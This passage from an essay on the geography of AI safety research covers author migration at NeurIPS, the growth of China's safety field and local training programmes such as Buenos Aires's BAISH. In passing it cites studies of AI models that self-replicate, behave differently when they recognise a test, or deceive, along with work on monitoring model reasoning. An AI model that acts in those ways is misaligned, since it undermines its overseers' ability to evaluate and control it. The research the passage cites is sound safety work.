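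The data can't show that outreach never reached the other five-sixths, because a tie means a job, a fellowship, a mentor or a grant. A doctoral student in Seoul who read *Superintelligence*, changed topic and wrote a paper with an ordinary supervisor would be counted as having no tie. The list of organisations is also selective, and if it omits a Chinese safety group, that group's papers count as having no tie.

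However, researchers could also take up the subject without any opinion about extinction. Once companies began selling chatbots, stopping users from tricking them into giving dangerous answers became a well-defined problem with commercial value. The jump after 2023 fits this explanation, but it also fits the burst of public attention to existential risk that year, so the timing doesn't show why researchers entered the field.

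These authors are an unusually promising part of the pool, whatever brought them to the subject. They have finished their training and found jobs, the stages where places are scarce. Outreach only has to interest them in the problems most relevant to severe harm, and some may already be working on those.

There are also many of them. A March 2026 Economist study of NeurIPS sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors, or between six and seven per paper. At that rate, the 804 papers without a known tie would list more than 5,000 names. Some people wrote several papers and many contributed little, but even a quarter of that number would be about twice McAleese's estimate of 600 full-time technical staff in the dedicated field.

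The dataset's published results aren't broken down by country. The three organisations that led the most safety papers are MATS in Berkeley (48), the Mila institute in Montreal (46) and Google DeepMind in London (42), though the team credited papers to Mila more leniently than to companies. All three are tracked organisations, so their locations are no guide to where authors without ties to a tracked organisation work. Someone could find out by adding authors' institutions to the public dataset. That would probably be more useful than another survey for deciding where to send a speaker.

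### Where AI researchers study and work

The best evidence on migration also comes from NeurIPS. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted at the 2019 conference. It then used LinkedIn and personal websites to find where all 675 authors had taken their first degrees and where they worked, treating the country of the first degree as a rough proxy for origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes the method. MacroPolo repeated the exercise for 2022, and The Economist applied the same method to its larger sample from 2025.

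| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |

Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed every accepted paper instead of a sample and also found that China had become the largest contributor.

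The last row matters most for outreach. In 2019, 56% of the authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions, where a campus group or visiting speaker could reach them in English. By 2025 that share had fallen to a little over a fifth. About 35% of authors at American institutions that year had a Chinese first degree, and those institutions had 32% of all authors, so this group made up about 11% of the conference.

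Sheehan and Zhuang found that most of the Chinese researchers in America had stayed. Of the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were at an American institution, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The main change is that more young people stay in China from the start. More also return after studying abroad. According to The Economist, 28% of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees had gone back by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

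Both groups have also grown because the conference has. NeurIPS accepted roughly 5,000 papers in 2025, with more authors on each than before. If the samples are representative, the number of author credits belonging to Chinese graduates in America rose about fourfold in six years, while the number for those in China rose about twentyfold. An American organiser therefore has more Chinese researchers nearby than six years ago, but they are a smaller share of Chinese researchers overall.

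By contrast, most Indian-educated researchers who publish at this level work abroad. In the 2019 sample, 11% of researchers at American institutions had a first degree from India, which works out at 6 or 7% of all authors. The Economist's country counts of leading AI researchers include only 28 people working in India, or 0.5%. The two figures are from different years, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. The Economist's counts add up to about 5,760, well above the number of authors in the 2025 sample, so they are more reliable as proportions than as headcounts. The proportions for China and the United States closely match those in the table.

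The same counts include very few people in other low- and middle-income countries. Vietnam has 8, Iran 6, Turkey 4, and Brazil and Colombia 3 each. Africa has only two, one in South Africa and one in Kenya. Excluding China, low- and middle-income countries together have 57 people, or 1% of the total, compared with 157 in Singapore.

NeurIPS authors are only part of the talent pool. Acceptance is difficult and favours large, well-funded groups, and many people who could learn to do alignment research would not get a paper in. An event in Lagos or Bogotá could reach such people, even though few NeurIPS authors work there. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in secretive companies that publish little. The table may therefore exaggerate China's lead.

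Counts with a lower threshold include many more people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 7.6% of the world's AI publications in computer science in 2024 to India, slightly more than the United States' 7.3%. China had 17.8% and Europe 11.1%. Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.2%, and sub-Saharan Africa had 0.8%, or about 2,000 papers. All these shares are too low because the database lists no country for well over a third of the papers.

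The report also uses figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies people outside China from their papers, datasets and models. By this count the United States had about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in 2025. India came second with 50,500, followed by Germany with 48,500 and the United Kingdom with 34,400. Brazil had 11,100, more than Sweden or Switzerland. The 21 countries in the published ranking have about 523,000 in total, and none is in Africa.

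Half a million is a high estimate of the pool, since it includes software engineers and medical imaging specialists who may not want to change fields. Only 19% of the Indian group and 18% of the Brazilian group have doctorates, compared with 42% in the United States and 51% in the United Kingdom. People without doctorates can do good alignment research, but they are more likely to need training in choosing a problem and writing a paper, so a course or a mentor might achieve more in India than a lecture.

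Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year alone. India still had the largest net loss of talent of any country in Zeki's data in 2025, but the loss was much smaller than before. Field-builders could once wait for many of the most ambitious people to arrive in California or Massachusetts. If the slowdown lasts, more of them will spend their careers in Bangalore or Hangzhou, and outreach that happens only on American campuses will miss them.

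### Ability that never reaches research

Some people who could do research are missing from these counts because they never become researchers. The best evidence of how many there are comes from mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed thousands of teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. National teams of school students all take the same difficult exam at the olympiad, so their scores measure mathematical ability before university on a common scale. Agarwal and Gaule then looked up who later earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much they published and how often others cited them.

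Each extra point a contestant scored predicted a higher chance of earning a doctorate, being widely cited and winning a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. But contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. That works out to about a third fewer citations per publication.

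The difference appears at all levels of ability. A chart on the American Economic Association's website shows the share of contestants at each score who earned a mathematics doctorate. The share is generally highest for high-income countries, followed by upper-middle-income, lower-middle-income and low-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule estimated that the world would produce new knowledge at least 10% faster if it made full use of talented people from developing countries.

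That estimate assumes that the missing mathematicians would have wanted the job. Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018), a commentary on an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that clever teenagers in poor countries may be less likely to choose a career in mathematics, and that this may be the right choice for them. An olympiad medallist from Hanoi who became a well-paid engineer, for example, has not obviously wasted their talent. But the commentary adds that many contestants from poorer countries disappear from view.

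The loss may be larger than 34%, because rich countries tend to coach their teams more, and a contestant who reached the same score with less coaching may have had more talent to begin with. But the contestants took the exam at least 25 years ago, before free online lectures and remote collaboration, and the gap may have narrowed since.

The 34% figure is not an estimate of the share of potential alignment researchers that the field is missing. Most alignment research is experimental work on neural networks, which depends on programming skill and judgement about experiments at least as much as on the kind of problem-solving that olympiads reward. The study also counts anyone who leaves mathematics as lost, but a former contestant who writes software in Manila may still belong to the talent pool for alignment.

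The stage at which the loss happens does carry over. Somebody had already found these teenagers, tested them and flown them to an international competition, and many of them still didn't become researchers. An outreach programme that consists mainly of finding talented people could lose many of them in the same way.

Much more talent is lost earlier. Marginal Revolution argues that most potentially great mathematicians in poorer countries go unnoticed, dropping out long before they could enter an olympiad, which is plausible given the state of schooling. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. They also report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and that many universities lack the computers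 and specialist staff for advanced AI courses. Better schools could greatly enlarge the talent pool in the long run, but a child who is ten now will not finish a doctorate until about 2043. For the next few years, outreach has to work with people who are already at university or beyond it.

### How unevenly countries share the research

Research on bias in AI systems is geographically concentrated, as alignment research is. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on the subject. First authors at American institutions wrote 48.7% of them, and South Asia, Africa and Latin America contributed very few, even though people in every country have an interest in whether a medical or hiring system works for them. India had the most of any under-represented country, with 20 first-authored papers to America's 337.

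Shrestha and colleagues summarise the imbalance with a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists normally apply to incomes. For n countries with x₁ to xₙ papers each, and an average of x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

G is the average difference in the number of papers between two countries, divided by twice the average number of papers per country. It would be 0 if every country published the same number, and close to 1 if one country out of many published everything. For first-authored papers on bias, G is 0.78 across 52 countries. The average country has about 13 papers, so the average difference between two countries is about 21.

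The 52 countries are only those with at least one paper. Including all of the world's roughly 195 countries, with the others counted as zeros, would raise the coefficient to 0.94. Whether to include them depends on whether one would expect a very small or very poor country to have any AI researchers.

By this measure, research on bias is no more concentrated than AI research in general. The Economist's counts for 47 countries give a Gini coefficient of 0.86. But the coefficient measures only how uneven the countries' shares are, not which countries lead. China and the United States together account for more than two-thirds of the researchers at NeurIPS. In bias research, the United States leads alone. American institutions had authors on 389 of the 692 papers, and Chinese institutions had authors on 60.

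That ratio is more than six to one, but it is less than two to one in ETO's count of safety articles, even though that count includes work on bias. China's safety articles are presumably more about other topics, such as robustness. Someone who used ETO's totals to plan outreach on fairness would look for Chinese collaborators in the wrong places, and the same could easily be true of alignment.

About half of the research on bias comes from the United States, even though that field has different founders, funders and concerns from alignment research. This suggests that alignment research's origins in a few Californian and English institutions only partly explain its geography. Rich universities and large technology companies would probably have drawn alignment research to the United States anyway, but they don't explain why China has so few of the dedicated staff in McAleese's count.

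### The pool by region

The table below compares the counts. It leaves out the conference safety papers, which have no national breakdown, and the olympiad contestants, whom Agarwal and Gaule grouped by national income. In the second column, an article with authors in two countries counts for both. The third column has the missing-country problem described above. The regional totals in the fourth and fifth columns are sums of the published country figures.

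| Region | Safety articles in the broad sense, 2019–2024 (ETO) | Share of all AI publications, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | Leading AI researchers by workplace (The Economist) | AI authors and inventors, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 7.3% | 1,810 (31%) | 220,500 |
| China | 6,772 | 17.8% | 2,152 (37%) | Not covered |
| Europe, including the United Kingdom | About 7,300 in the four largest producers | 11.1% | 921 (16%) | 164,900 in ten countries |
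| Rest of East Asia and the Pacific | About 2,100 in Australia and Japan | About 9% | 573 (10%) | 33,400 in four countries |
| India | 2,327 | 7.6% | 28 (0.5%) | 50,500 |
| Latin America | At most 931 in any country | 1.2%, with the Caribbean | 9 (0.2%) | 11,100 in Brazil |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | At most 931 in any country | 0.8% | 2 (under 0.1%) | Not covered |

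## China

More leading AI researchers work in China than in any other country, by The Economist's count. Yet in 2023 a Chinese writer on LessWrong guessed that fewer than ten people in China were working on technical alignment, after more than five years of efforts to build the field. Since then, Chinese universities have opened safety laboratories, and Chinese institutions now publish 50 to 60 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from outreach, and from what kind.

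### How the arguments reached China

A few Chinese scientists voiced fears about advanced AI as early as 2016, but such talk was rare until OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who both belonged to a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence. They drew their summary of possible approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They acknowledged that China had paid the subject little attention and recommended studying the debate abroad more closely.

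Also in 2021, Huang endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on alignment. So did Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the country's top laboratories. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese conference. Some very senior people in Chinese AI had therefore encountered the arguments about AI risk in nearly their original form well before ChatGPT was released.

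Organised outreach was tiny, and much of it came from Concordia AI, a Beijing group whose Chinese name is Anyuan. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a University of Hong Kong graduate and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, according to the Carnegie Council podcast interview *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). By 2022 Concordia had run what one of its analysts called the first lecture series on alignment in China, with speakers including Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark. Its staff also translated English writing on alignment to attract an audience. The same analyst said that many Chinese safety researchers still worked on robustness and interpretability, and fewer on how to specify a system's goals.

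Concordia also explains Chinese AI safety work to foreigners. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports began in October 2023, and much of what English speakers know about the field there comes from them. The group isn't a neutral observer, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, Concordia's Tse called for urgent international agreement on which AI risks are intolerable. Its surveys of expert opinion concentrate on experts who have expressed concern, so its reports are better evidence that concern exists than of how common it is.

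### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 a small group of prominent scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The conveners were Russell, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and two professors at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao is the only scientist in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu.

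CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, published the joint statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four of the 19 signatories held posts at Chinese institutions. The signatories warned that future systems might escape human control altogether, and wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is slightly stronger, because it replaces "may" with 将, which normally means "will". This could be a translator's mistake, but Chinese readers saw some of their best-known computer scientists sign the firmer claim. The signatories also wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

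The second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Beijing in March 2024. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They agreed on five red lines, which are things that AI systems should never do: replicate autonomously, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive. On the second day, they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and discussed existential risk with them. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR AI, an American non-profit that helped to start the dialogues.

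Later statements put less weight on extinction. The signatories in Venice warned in September 2024 that loss of control or malicious use could have "catastrophic outcomes", as Futurism reported. A fourth meeting followed in Shanghai in 2025 and a fifth in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the London statement as mainly about cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The signatories expected people with little technical skill to acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They mentioned loss of control among future challenges.

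The change of emphasis may not reflect a change in beliefs. Cyberattacks had become an urgent problem by 2026, and two rival governments can cooperate more easily against hackers than against a hypothetical AI system.

It is also hard to tell whether the dialogues persuaded anyone, because the organisers invited people who were willing to sign. Zhang Hongjiang, one of the four Chinese signatories in 2023, had endorsed Russell's book two years earlier. The statements do show younger researchers in China who wonder whether the subject is respectable that a scientist such as Yao can sign a statement about existential risk alongside foreigners and keep a senior position.

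### The sceptical account of 2023

The LessWrong writer, who had worked at small companies and completed one semester of graduate study, gave a much bleaker account in two posts. The first described a community with almost no members. Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build a field for over five years, but the writer could see no such field. Expatriates and people living abroad filled the online forums, mostly writing in English and repeating Western ideas. Concordia was the only significant safety group, and it did no technical research.

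The writer knew of one group in China working on technical alignment. Its founder was funding it personally and could not navigate the Western non-profit grant system. Someone from a Chinese group commented that a lack of money was slowing their work. The group was using mathematical logic to study what happens to a system's goals when its understanding of the world changes.

The sequel, *AI Safety in China*, guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had safety jobs of any kind. Most were expatriates and most belonged to the effective altruism movement. Fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment.

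By this account, when the writer raised AI risk with Chinese engineering colleagues, they usually found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid well, and went back to what they were doing. The appeal to altruism put them off. Volunteering seemed naive, and people laughed at the idea of going to university to change the world. A reader suggested this was because many Chinese families remember losing out to people who claimed to be morally superior. The writer also thought Chinese researchers resented safety employers who wanted them to promise never to work on making AI more capable.

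The proposed remedy was to replace talks with research jobs. A donor would pay well-regarded researchers more than they could earn elsewhere to do open-ended technical work, perhaps on interpretability. Their friends would hear about it, and the field would gain status. The writer thought the best machine learning graduates started on more than $100,000 a year, while competent graduates whom a Western company might hire cost about $30,000. At those rates, $1 million would pay at most 10 of the first group or about 33 of the second for a year, not counting spending on computers.

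The writer valued the research mainly for its effect on opinion. Chinese leaders listen to experts, so a community of respected researchers might eventually change policy.

Other readers disagreed with much of this. One who had left China in 2015 knew many young Chinese people who cared about equality and doing good. A Chinese magazine had recently interviewed this reader about AI safety, and the article had more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Another reader thought the language barrier explained nearly everything. A third complained, fairly, that the first post offered almost no evidence. But article views are weak evidence too, and nobody on either side had surveyed Chinese researchers.

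### What happened next

Concordia AI keeps a database of papers by Chinese institutions on frontier AI safety, its term for the safety of the most advanced systems. Its counts come from three publications. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) is Concordia's second full report, and its *AI Safety in China* (2025) reviews developments in 2024. The latest count comes from *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. Concordia published the newest edition of its report that month.

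| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from April | About 7 | No comparable count |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| 2024 | 18 | 24 in December |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | No comparable count |

A laboratory counts as a key group only if one of its researchers has been a lead or senior author on at least three of the papers. Most of the groups added in 2024 were at universities.

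The number of papers per month was flat during 2024, and Concordia suspected that interest had levelled off after the excitement over ChatGPT. The number has since tripled. Labenz says it has risen more than tenfold since 2023, from "a couple" of papers a month, but Concordia's average for 2023 implies a rise of about eightfold.

The LessWrong estimate of fewer than ten people was probably too low even in 2023, since so few people could hardly have produced seven papers a month. It may have included only people who thought of themselves as working on alignment. McAleese's 2025 headcount omits the same kind of people, as it lists only one Chinese technical organisation although Concordia had already counted 24 research groups.

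Labenz's explanation for the mismatch is that an American non-profit with an unusual idea needs to convince only one rich donor, while Chinese non-profits need more official approval and mostly provide conventional social services. This leaves university professors to do most of the safety research in China, which has very little that resembles a Berkeley non-profit.

Many of the papers, like most safety papers at the main conferences, deal with ordinary problems in present-day models. Others are clearly about severe risks. In December 2024 a Chinese team published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, nine months after the scientists in Beijing had named autonomous replication as a red line. In 2025, *Evaluation Faking* examined models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and *DeceptionBench* measured deception in realistic situations.

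Chinese researchers also produced one of the field's standard overviews, *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which a team led from Peking University published in October 2023. Concordia's Tse co-wrote it, as did Gao Wen, who had written about *Superintelligence* two years earlier.

Several Chinese institutions now work on AI safety. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment together with two universities, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Superalignment means aligning AI systems more capable than people. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a framework for managing severe AI risks. The lab also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026,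 Tsinghua University announced the launch of an AI safety hub.

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Karson Elmgren and two co-authors (AI Frontiers, October 2025), found that it was a coalition of existing institutions with eminent leaders, including Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, but no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It still does this, and Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a workshop it organised in Shanghai in July.

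The association has no staff, so it is not much use to a student who wants a research job. It may still help indirectly, by making it hard for a department head to dismiss existential risk from AI as an eccentric foreign concern. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and an official from a powerful government commission has confirmed that the state backs the association.

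Chinese companies have promised more on safety than they have delivered. Seventeen Chinese developers signed safety commitments in December 2024, but Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier international pledge had fulfilled it. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Five of the ten companies that Labenz discusses publish safety evaluations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department.

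### Which of the 2023 claims still hold

China now has an AI safety field, so the claim in the LessWrong posts that it had none is out of date. The writer also thought that the authorities did not yet see AI safety as a real issue, but in July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that as AI advances, "safeguards against loss of control must improve" more rapidly. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

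The claim about altruism has held up better, although the evidence is only suggestive. Labenz asked a professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they didn't, and was surprised that Americans did. They also didn't read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about dangerous AI, which the professor considered too political. Labenz found that Chinese safety researchers mostly have conventional academic careers and talk about reliability and the behaviour of AI agents. He agreed not to identify the people he met, so nobody can check these conversations, but they are consistent with a field that grew without the movement's style or vocabulary.

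Researchers who dislike the talk of altruism don't necessarily reject the institutions that came out of it. Speakers at the Tsinghua launch said they wanted to model their hub on Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two shared workplaces for safety researchers. Their slides showed the logos of American and British safety groups as examples to follow. The writer's advice to separate AI safety from effective altruism looks sound for presenting the subject in China, but it doesn't follow that Chinese researchers want nothing to do with people from the movement.

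The requirement to stay away from capabilities research also looks like bad advice for China. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, argues that safety and capability should rise together along a 45-degree line. Labenz found that this had become the organising idea of Chinese AI safety. Under this approach, the same scientist can build powerful models and study their dangers, which some Western safety researchers would see as adding to the risk.

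Nobody has tried the main proposal, which is to pay star researchers above the market rate. The growth since 2023 supports the reasoning behind it, because the field expanded once scientists could get publications, promotions and salaries from safety research. But universities, the state and companies provided most of those careers, so the growth isn't evidence that a foreign donor would have achieved the same by paying high salaries.

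No newer description of the forums full of expatriates seems to exist. They matter less now that the research has moved into universities.

It is hard to tell how much outreach contributed, because Chinese and American companies were building the same technology and would have run into many of the same problems anyway. Labenz believes that years of contact helped but that much of the convergence would have happened without it. The timing fits both outreach and shared technology as explanations, since ChatGPT appeared less than a year before the first International Dialogue. The clearest evidence of influence is specific borrowings, such as the British testing software or the references to Western research agendas in Chinese papers. These show that Chinese scientists used foreign work, but they could have found it on their own.

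### Obstacles particular to China

Foreign organisations can't fund student groups in China as freely as they might in Germany. Since 2017 Chinese law has required foreign non-profits to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or to carry out temporary projects through a Chinese partner. People and groups in China may not take money for activities on behalf of a foreign non-profit that has done neither. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes fall under separate rules, so a visiting professor is much easier to arrange than a foreign-funded student group.

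Ambiguous vocabulary is a bigger problem for outreach in China than a shortage of translators. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use it also covers political security. A Chinese engineer who hears that someone works on AI *anquan* may well think of censorship first. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public must register it with the government, which tests it against a list of prohibited content, including violations of "core socialist values". By the end of 2024 the government had registered 302 systems under these rules.

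China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of China's official idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the Communist Party's aims seriously constrain scientists and companies. A foreign donor who supports "safety" research in China could end up improving political censorship. Labenz replies that censorship is only one of the concerns, because the people he met took content rules for granted and talked constantly about whether they could keep AI agents under control. The standards committee that wrote the content tests also listed loss of control as a risk in a separate 2024 framework. A funder would have to examine each project to know which kind of safety it served.

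Discussions in Chinese and English also take place on separate platforms, and information flows mostly from English to Chinese. Executives at a large Chinese technology company told Labenz that they use an AI agent to read the American debate about AI safety and report on it every day. He could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua hub's launch. Foreign organisers who read only English may therefore explain arguments to Chinese researchers who already know them.

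Some people in China suspect that AI safety is a Western plot to slow the country down, though Labenz, who had heard of this view, met nobody who held it. The suspicion has some basis. A LessWrong writer asked readers to imagine a Chinese scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few American researchers wanted a treaty to limit AI, just as the US government was trying to cripple China's AI industry. Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to competition with other countries. People in China will hear a request for their country to restrain itself very differently from an invitation to solve a technical problem together.

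American policy has also made contact harder. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid all conversation, but Elmgren and colleagues point out that the limits are unclear in a technical field, and cautious people will avoid some conversations that are allowed. The listing was unlucky for outreach because the academy's chairman had endorsed Russell's book and signed the first dialogue statement.

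The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Contributors to Lawfare wrote that nearly every AI researcher they spoke to there complained about a lack of computing power. OpenAI refuses accounts to people with Chinese phone numbers, so in 2023 many people in China had little direct experience of its best model. This block matters less for research now because Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download and examine. A joint American and British evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was roughly as capable as the best American models of six months earlier.

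China has begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met the developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Companies would get simplified licences for further open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

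The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) saw the draft as a possible turn away from openly available models, while Concordia wrote in its newsletter that the draft did not mean the end of such models. The exemption for published work would protect the most common kind of exchange among alignment researchers, which is reading one another's papers and testing one another's public models. Joint work on an unreleased Chinese model could need a licence. University lawyers who aren't sure whether a collaboration needs one may advise against work that the final rules would have allowed.

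Official relations have improved a little. The two governments opened a dialogue on AI in May 2026, and their leaders met in the autumn. If the talks last, Chinese scientists may find it safer to accept foreign invitations, though the next dispute could quickly reverse that.

### Persuading senior scientists and recruiting students

Some experts in China took up AI existential risk early. Huang and Gao wrote their article in 2021, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in 2023, before most of the papers and institutions appeared. Yao is now dean of the Tsinghua college that houses the safety hub, and he helps to lead CnAISDA. The LessWrong writer had expected well-paid researchers to come first and slowly win over the experts, then the government.

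The order of events doesn't prove that Yao's support caused the rest, but he has unusual influence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, told China Media Project that Yao is probably the most respected computer scientist in China and among those the government listens to most. Xi has written him a personal letter. Many of the country's leading AI scientists and entrepreneurs studied in the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme. Unlike a student group, a professor of his standing can put alignment on a syllabus, approve a thesis topic and create a research post.

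Persuading senior people also fits more easily with Chinese politics. A foreign university can invite a Tsinghua dean to a three-day meeting without setting up an organisation in China. The meeting needs a good translator, a serious programme and foreign scientists of similar standing. This is expensive per person but cheap overall because there are few people to reach.

Eminent signatories may produce only statements. They are busy, many no longer do much research, and they can support "safety" in general without directing any money towards severe risks. A reasonable test of the dialogues would be whether the signatories' own departments hired people or accepted students to work on loss of control in the following years. The hub at Tsinghua counts in the dialogues' favour, but nobody seems to have checked this for all the Chinese signatories.

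There is even less evidence on recruiting students. Nobody has published figures on how many people who attended Concordia's lectures later worked on alignment. Few students in the 2024 survey at Tsinghua and Peking universities thought that AI could threaten humanity, so a clear account of the arguments could still help. However, the colleagues in the LessWrong posts had heard the arguments and found them interesting, but lacked jobs in alignment.

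Opportunities to research alignment in China have changed more than anything else since 2023. A student in Beijing who becomes convinced that alignment matters can now look for a supervisor among dozens of research groups, so a lecture that would have produced no researchers three years ago might now lead a student to a doctorate in the field. Chinese professors are still much better placed to give that lecture than foreigners, who are subject to the law on foreign non-profits and few of whom can answer a sceptical question in Chinese.

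Future recruitment may resemble the Tsinghua hub's. The hub plans to pay for its students to spend time at safety hubs abroad and to bring foreign researchers to Beijing. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving there. Labenz heard at the launch that the hub's money came from neither the government nor the university, and took it to be philanthropic. If he is right, at least one donor is now willing to fund this kind of research in China, whereas the founder of the technical group could not find one in 2023.

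## How local groups in other regions find and train researchers

A student in Buenos Aires, Nairobi or Manila who becomes interested in alignment has very few local supervisors to approach. Volunteers and small non-profits in these cities have tried to guide students all the way from their first meeting to their first paper. Some of the people they trained now work in the field, but several programmes have closed, and most groups know little about what their participants went on to do.

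### The parts of a local programme

Most programmes do some or all of five things: find students, introduce the arguments about AI risk in a short course, teach technical skills in a longer course or residential camp, supervise a first research project, and help participants move on to a fellowship or job. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024, does all five in one city.

BAISH's monthly social events attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers, according to its 2026 funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*. Newcomers can take a 13-week introductory course, with two and a half hours in person each Friday and about three hours of reading. BAISH gives a certificate to anyone who attends seven of the nine sessions and completes a final project.

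People who want technical practice can join a weekly workshop, where they discuss a recent safety paper and then implement its methods. BAISH expects good English for both the workshop and the introductory course, presumably because most of the reading is in English. This will exclude some capable Argentinian students.

The supervised project is a six-month scholarship called AISAR (AI Safety Argentina). Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for it. Scholars work with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires and spend 20 hours a week on a topic such as interpretability or oversight. BAISH lists a stipend of $600 a month plus a computing budget. Six people took part in the first round, in the second half of 2025, and the next has 15 places. More than 80 people have taken the hub's courses, so even the larger round has room for fewer than one in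 five of them.

Members have written papers on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on using debates between AI systems to help people supervise them. They have also built a toolkit for strengthening tests of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI. Much of this work began at hackathons, where teams produce a project in a weekend, and some of it had co-authors at established groups abroad. BAISH's publications list includes Table Top Agents, a tool for exploring AI governance scenarios that co-founder Luca De Leo built at a hackathon in November 2025.

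The hub's WhatsApp group has more than 250 people and is probably the largest such community in Latin America, according to a Brazilian researcher's 2026 survey of AI safety in the region. Yet 16 volunteers with limited hours run the hub, helped by a few part-time staff whom the directors pay out of their own donations.

### Camps in Brazil and a fellowship in Mexico

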